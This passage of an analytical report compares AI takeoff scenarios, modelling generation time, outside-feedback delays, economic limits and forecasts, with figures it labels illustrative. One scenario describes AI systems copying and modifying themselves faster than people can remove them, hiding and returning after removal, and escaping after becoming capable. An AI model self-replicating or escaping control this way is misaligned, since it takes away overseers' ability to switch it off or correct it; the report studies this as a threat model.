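None of these models has a term for customers, rivals or tests. In them, growth depends on capability, labour and computing power, so they implicitly assume that a better system would always recognize and keep an improvement. No published result shows how the forecasts change if the selection account is right, so the rest of this comparison is this report's own analysis, and its figures are illustrative.

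Outside pressure takes time to act, and that time becomes part of each generation. Let *D* be the months of research in a generation, *s* the factor by which AI speeds up that research, and *W* the months spent waiting for the outside world. Generation time is then

*T* = *D*/*s* + *W*

Suppose a generation now takes five months of research and one month of waiting. If AI makes the research 10 times faster, a generation takes 1.5 months. If AI makes it 100 times faster, a generation still takes 1.05 months. Because the month of waiting remains, the loop can never run more than six times as fast as it does now. If a generation instead took three months of research and three months of waiting, the loop could never run more than twice as fast.

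Part of the wait comes from building tests. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry, already worth $10 billion, that makes practice environments for AI. A company hires an expert in, say, corporate buyouts, who designs a realistic set of files, a task and criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these environments. AI now helps with the work, for instance by interviewing the experts, so this part of the wait is shrinking. But an AI that has passed the existing tests can't learn much more from them, and human experts will struggle to write tests beyond human ability.

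Rivals and users also take time to respond. In self-play, the opponent improves as soon as the system does, but a competing company has to see a product before it can react. Some faults appear only after people have used a system for months, and engineers can't confirm how well a new chip design works until a factory has made the chip.

Both accounts include a minimum generation time, since a self-improving lab also has to wait for its experiments. But only in the selection account can progress stop while improvements are still available. Suppose the next doubling of capability would cost a company $10 billion and bring in $40 billion, and that with each further doubling the cost triples but the revenue only doubles. The first four doublings are profitable. The fifth would cost $810 billion and bring in $640 billion, so the company stops, just as brains stop growing when the energy is more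 useful elsewhere. Growth equations leave out this limit because they assume that somebody will always pay for the next step.

An AI that could write reliable tests for itself would avoid much of the wait for outside feedback, as self-play programs do in Go. Outside pressure would therefore slow a takeoff less if AI could learn to judge its own work in fields without fixed rules.

### Four possible takeoffs

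The two accounts can combine in different ways, with different results for speed and for who ends up in control. For a rough comparison, suppose again that the first doubling takes 6 months, that *p* is 1.2 where AI does the research, and that no doubling can take less than 3 months. Suppose also that rivalry between companies that use AI for research doubles *k*, because they invest more:

| | Time for ten doublings | Concentration | Warning signs |
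|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement alone | 38 months | High, possibly a single project | Generation times shrink inside one lab; gains continue after funding or rivalry weakens |
| Competition alone | 60 months if investment keeps growing fast enough | Spread over several companies | Costs rise faster than capability; progress slows when funding does |
| Both | 30 months | A few leaders, or one if leaks are slow | Several companies accelerate together; testing periods get shorter; companies keep their best research tools to themselves |
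| Selection without human control | No clear rate | Many lineages that nobody directs | Unauthorized copies; variants that return after removal; abilities that no released model has |

*Self-improvement alone* could happen in a government project, or in a company so far ahead that it no longer worries about rivals. Most of the warning signs would be visible only to insiders. Ord's proposal that companies report generation times would be most valuable in this case, because falling prices and new products might not reveal the change.

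In the *competition alone* case, people do the research and rivalry makes them do more of it. Ideas get harder to find, so steady doublings require steadily growing investment, and a financial crisis could end the takeoff. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* offers a biological parallel. Evolution improves some of its own mechanisms, such as mutation rates and the choice of mates, yet this has never led to runaway growth. AI already does part of the research at the leading companies, so this case no longer describes the industry exactly.

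When both forces act, their effects don't simply multiply. Without the 3-month minimum, doubling *k* would cut the time for ten doublings from 35 months to 17. With the minimum, every doubling takes 3 months from the start, so the total is 30 months and AI's growing skill at research no longer shortens it. Lowering the minimum would then be the most valuable thing a company could do. Safety testing is part of generation time, so a company in a close race would gain speed by testing less, and it would gain most when its models were improving fastest.

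Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one company would pull far ahead. That depends on how fast methods leak to competitors compared with how fast capability grows. Lambert wrote in March 2026 that two or perhaps three labs were becoming an oligopoly with access to the best models.

*Selection without human control* would begin if AI systems could copy and modify themselves faster than people could remove them. Their numbers could grow within days, but as with malware, most variants would probably gain more from hiding or copying themselves faster than from becoming smarter. This is therefore the least likely route to a quick intelligence explosion, but it would be the hardest to stop, because there would be no company to regulate and no single system to switch off. It could also follow one of the other cases, if people made a system very capable and it escaped.

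Changing the invented figures would alter the times in the table more than their order. With a minimum of one month, for example, competition and self-improvement together would need only about 18 months, and the gap between this and competition alone would widen. If *p* were 0.8, the effect of self-improvement would fade, and only growing investment could keep the doublings from slowing.

### Current forecasts

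People who have followed this debate closely still make very different forecasts. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Naam expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has, but sees no evidence of a sudden explosion anytime soon. He adds that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Smith, who wrote the introduction to Naam's essay, is agnostic about an explosion but thinks the AI of 2040 will look godlike either way.

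A forecast date for AI reaching a certain level doesn't show how fast it will move beyond that level or what will drive the progress. One forecaster might choose a late date because self-improvement looks too weak to sustain itself, while another might choose the same date because they expect companies to run out of money or reliable tests. These forecasters should react very differently to news that a lab had halved its generation time.
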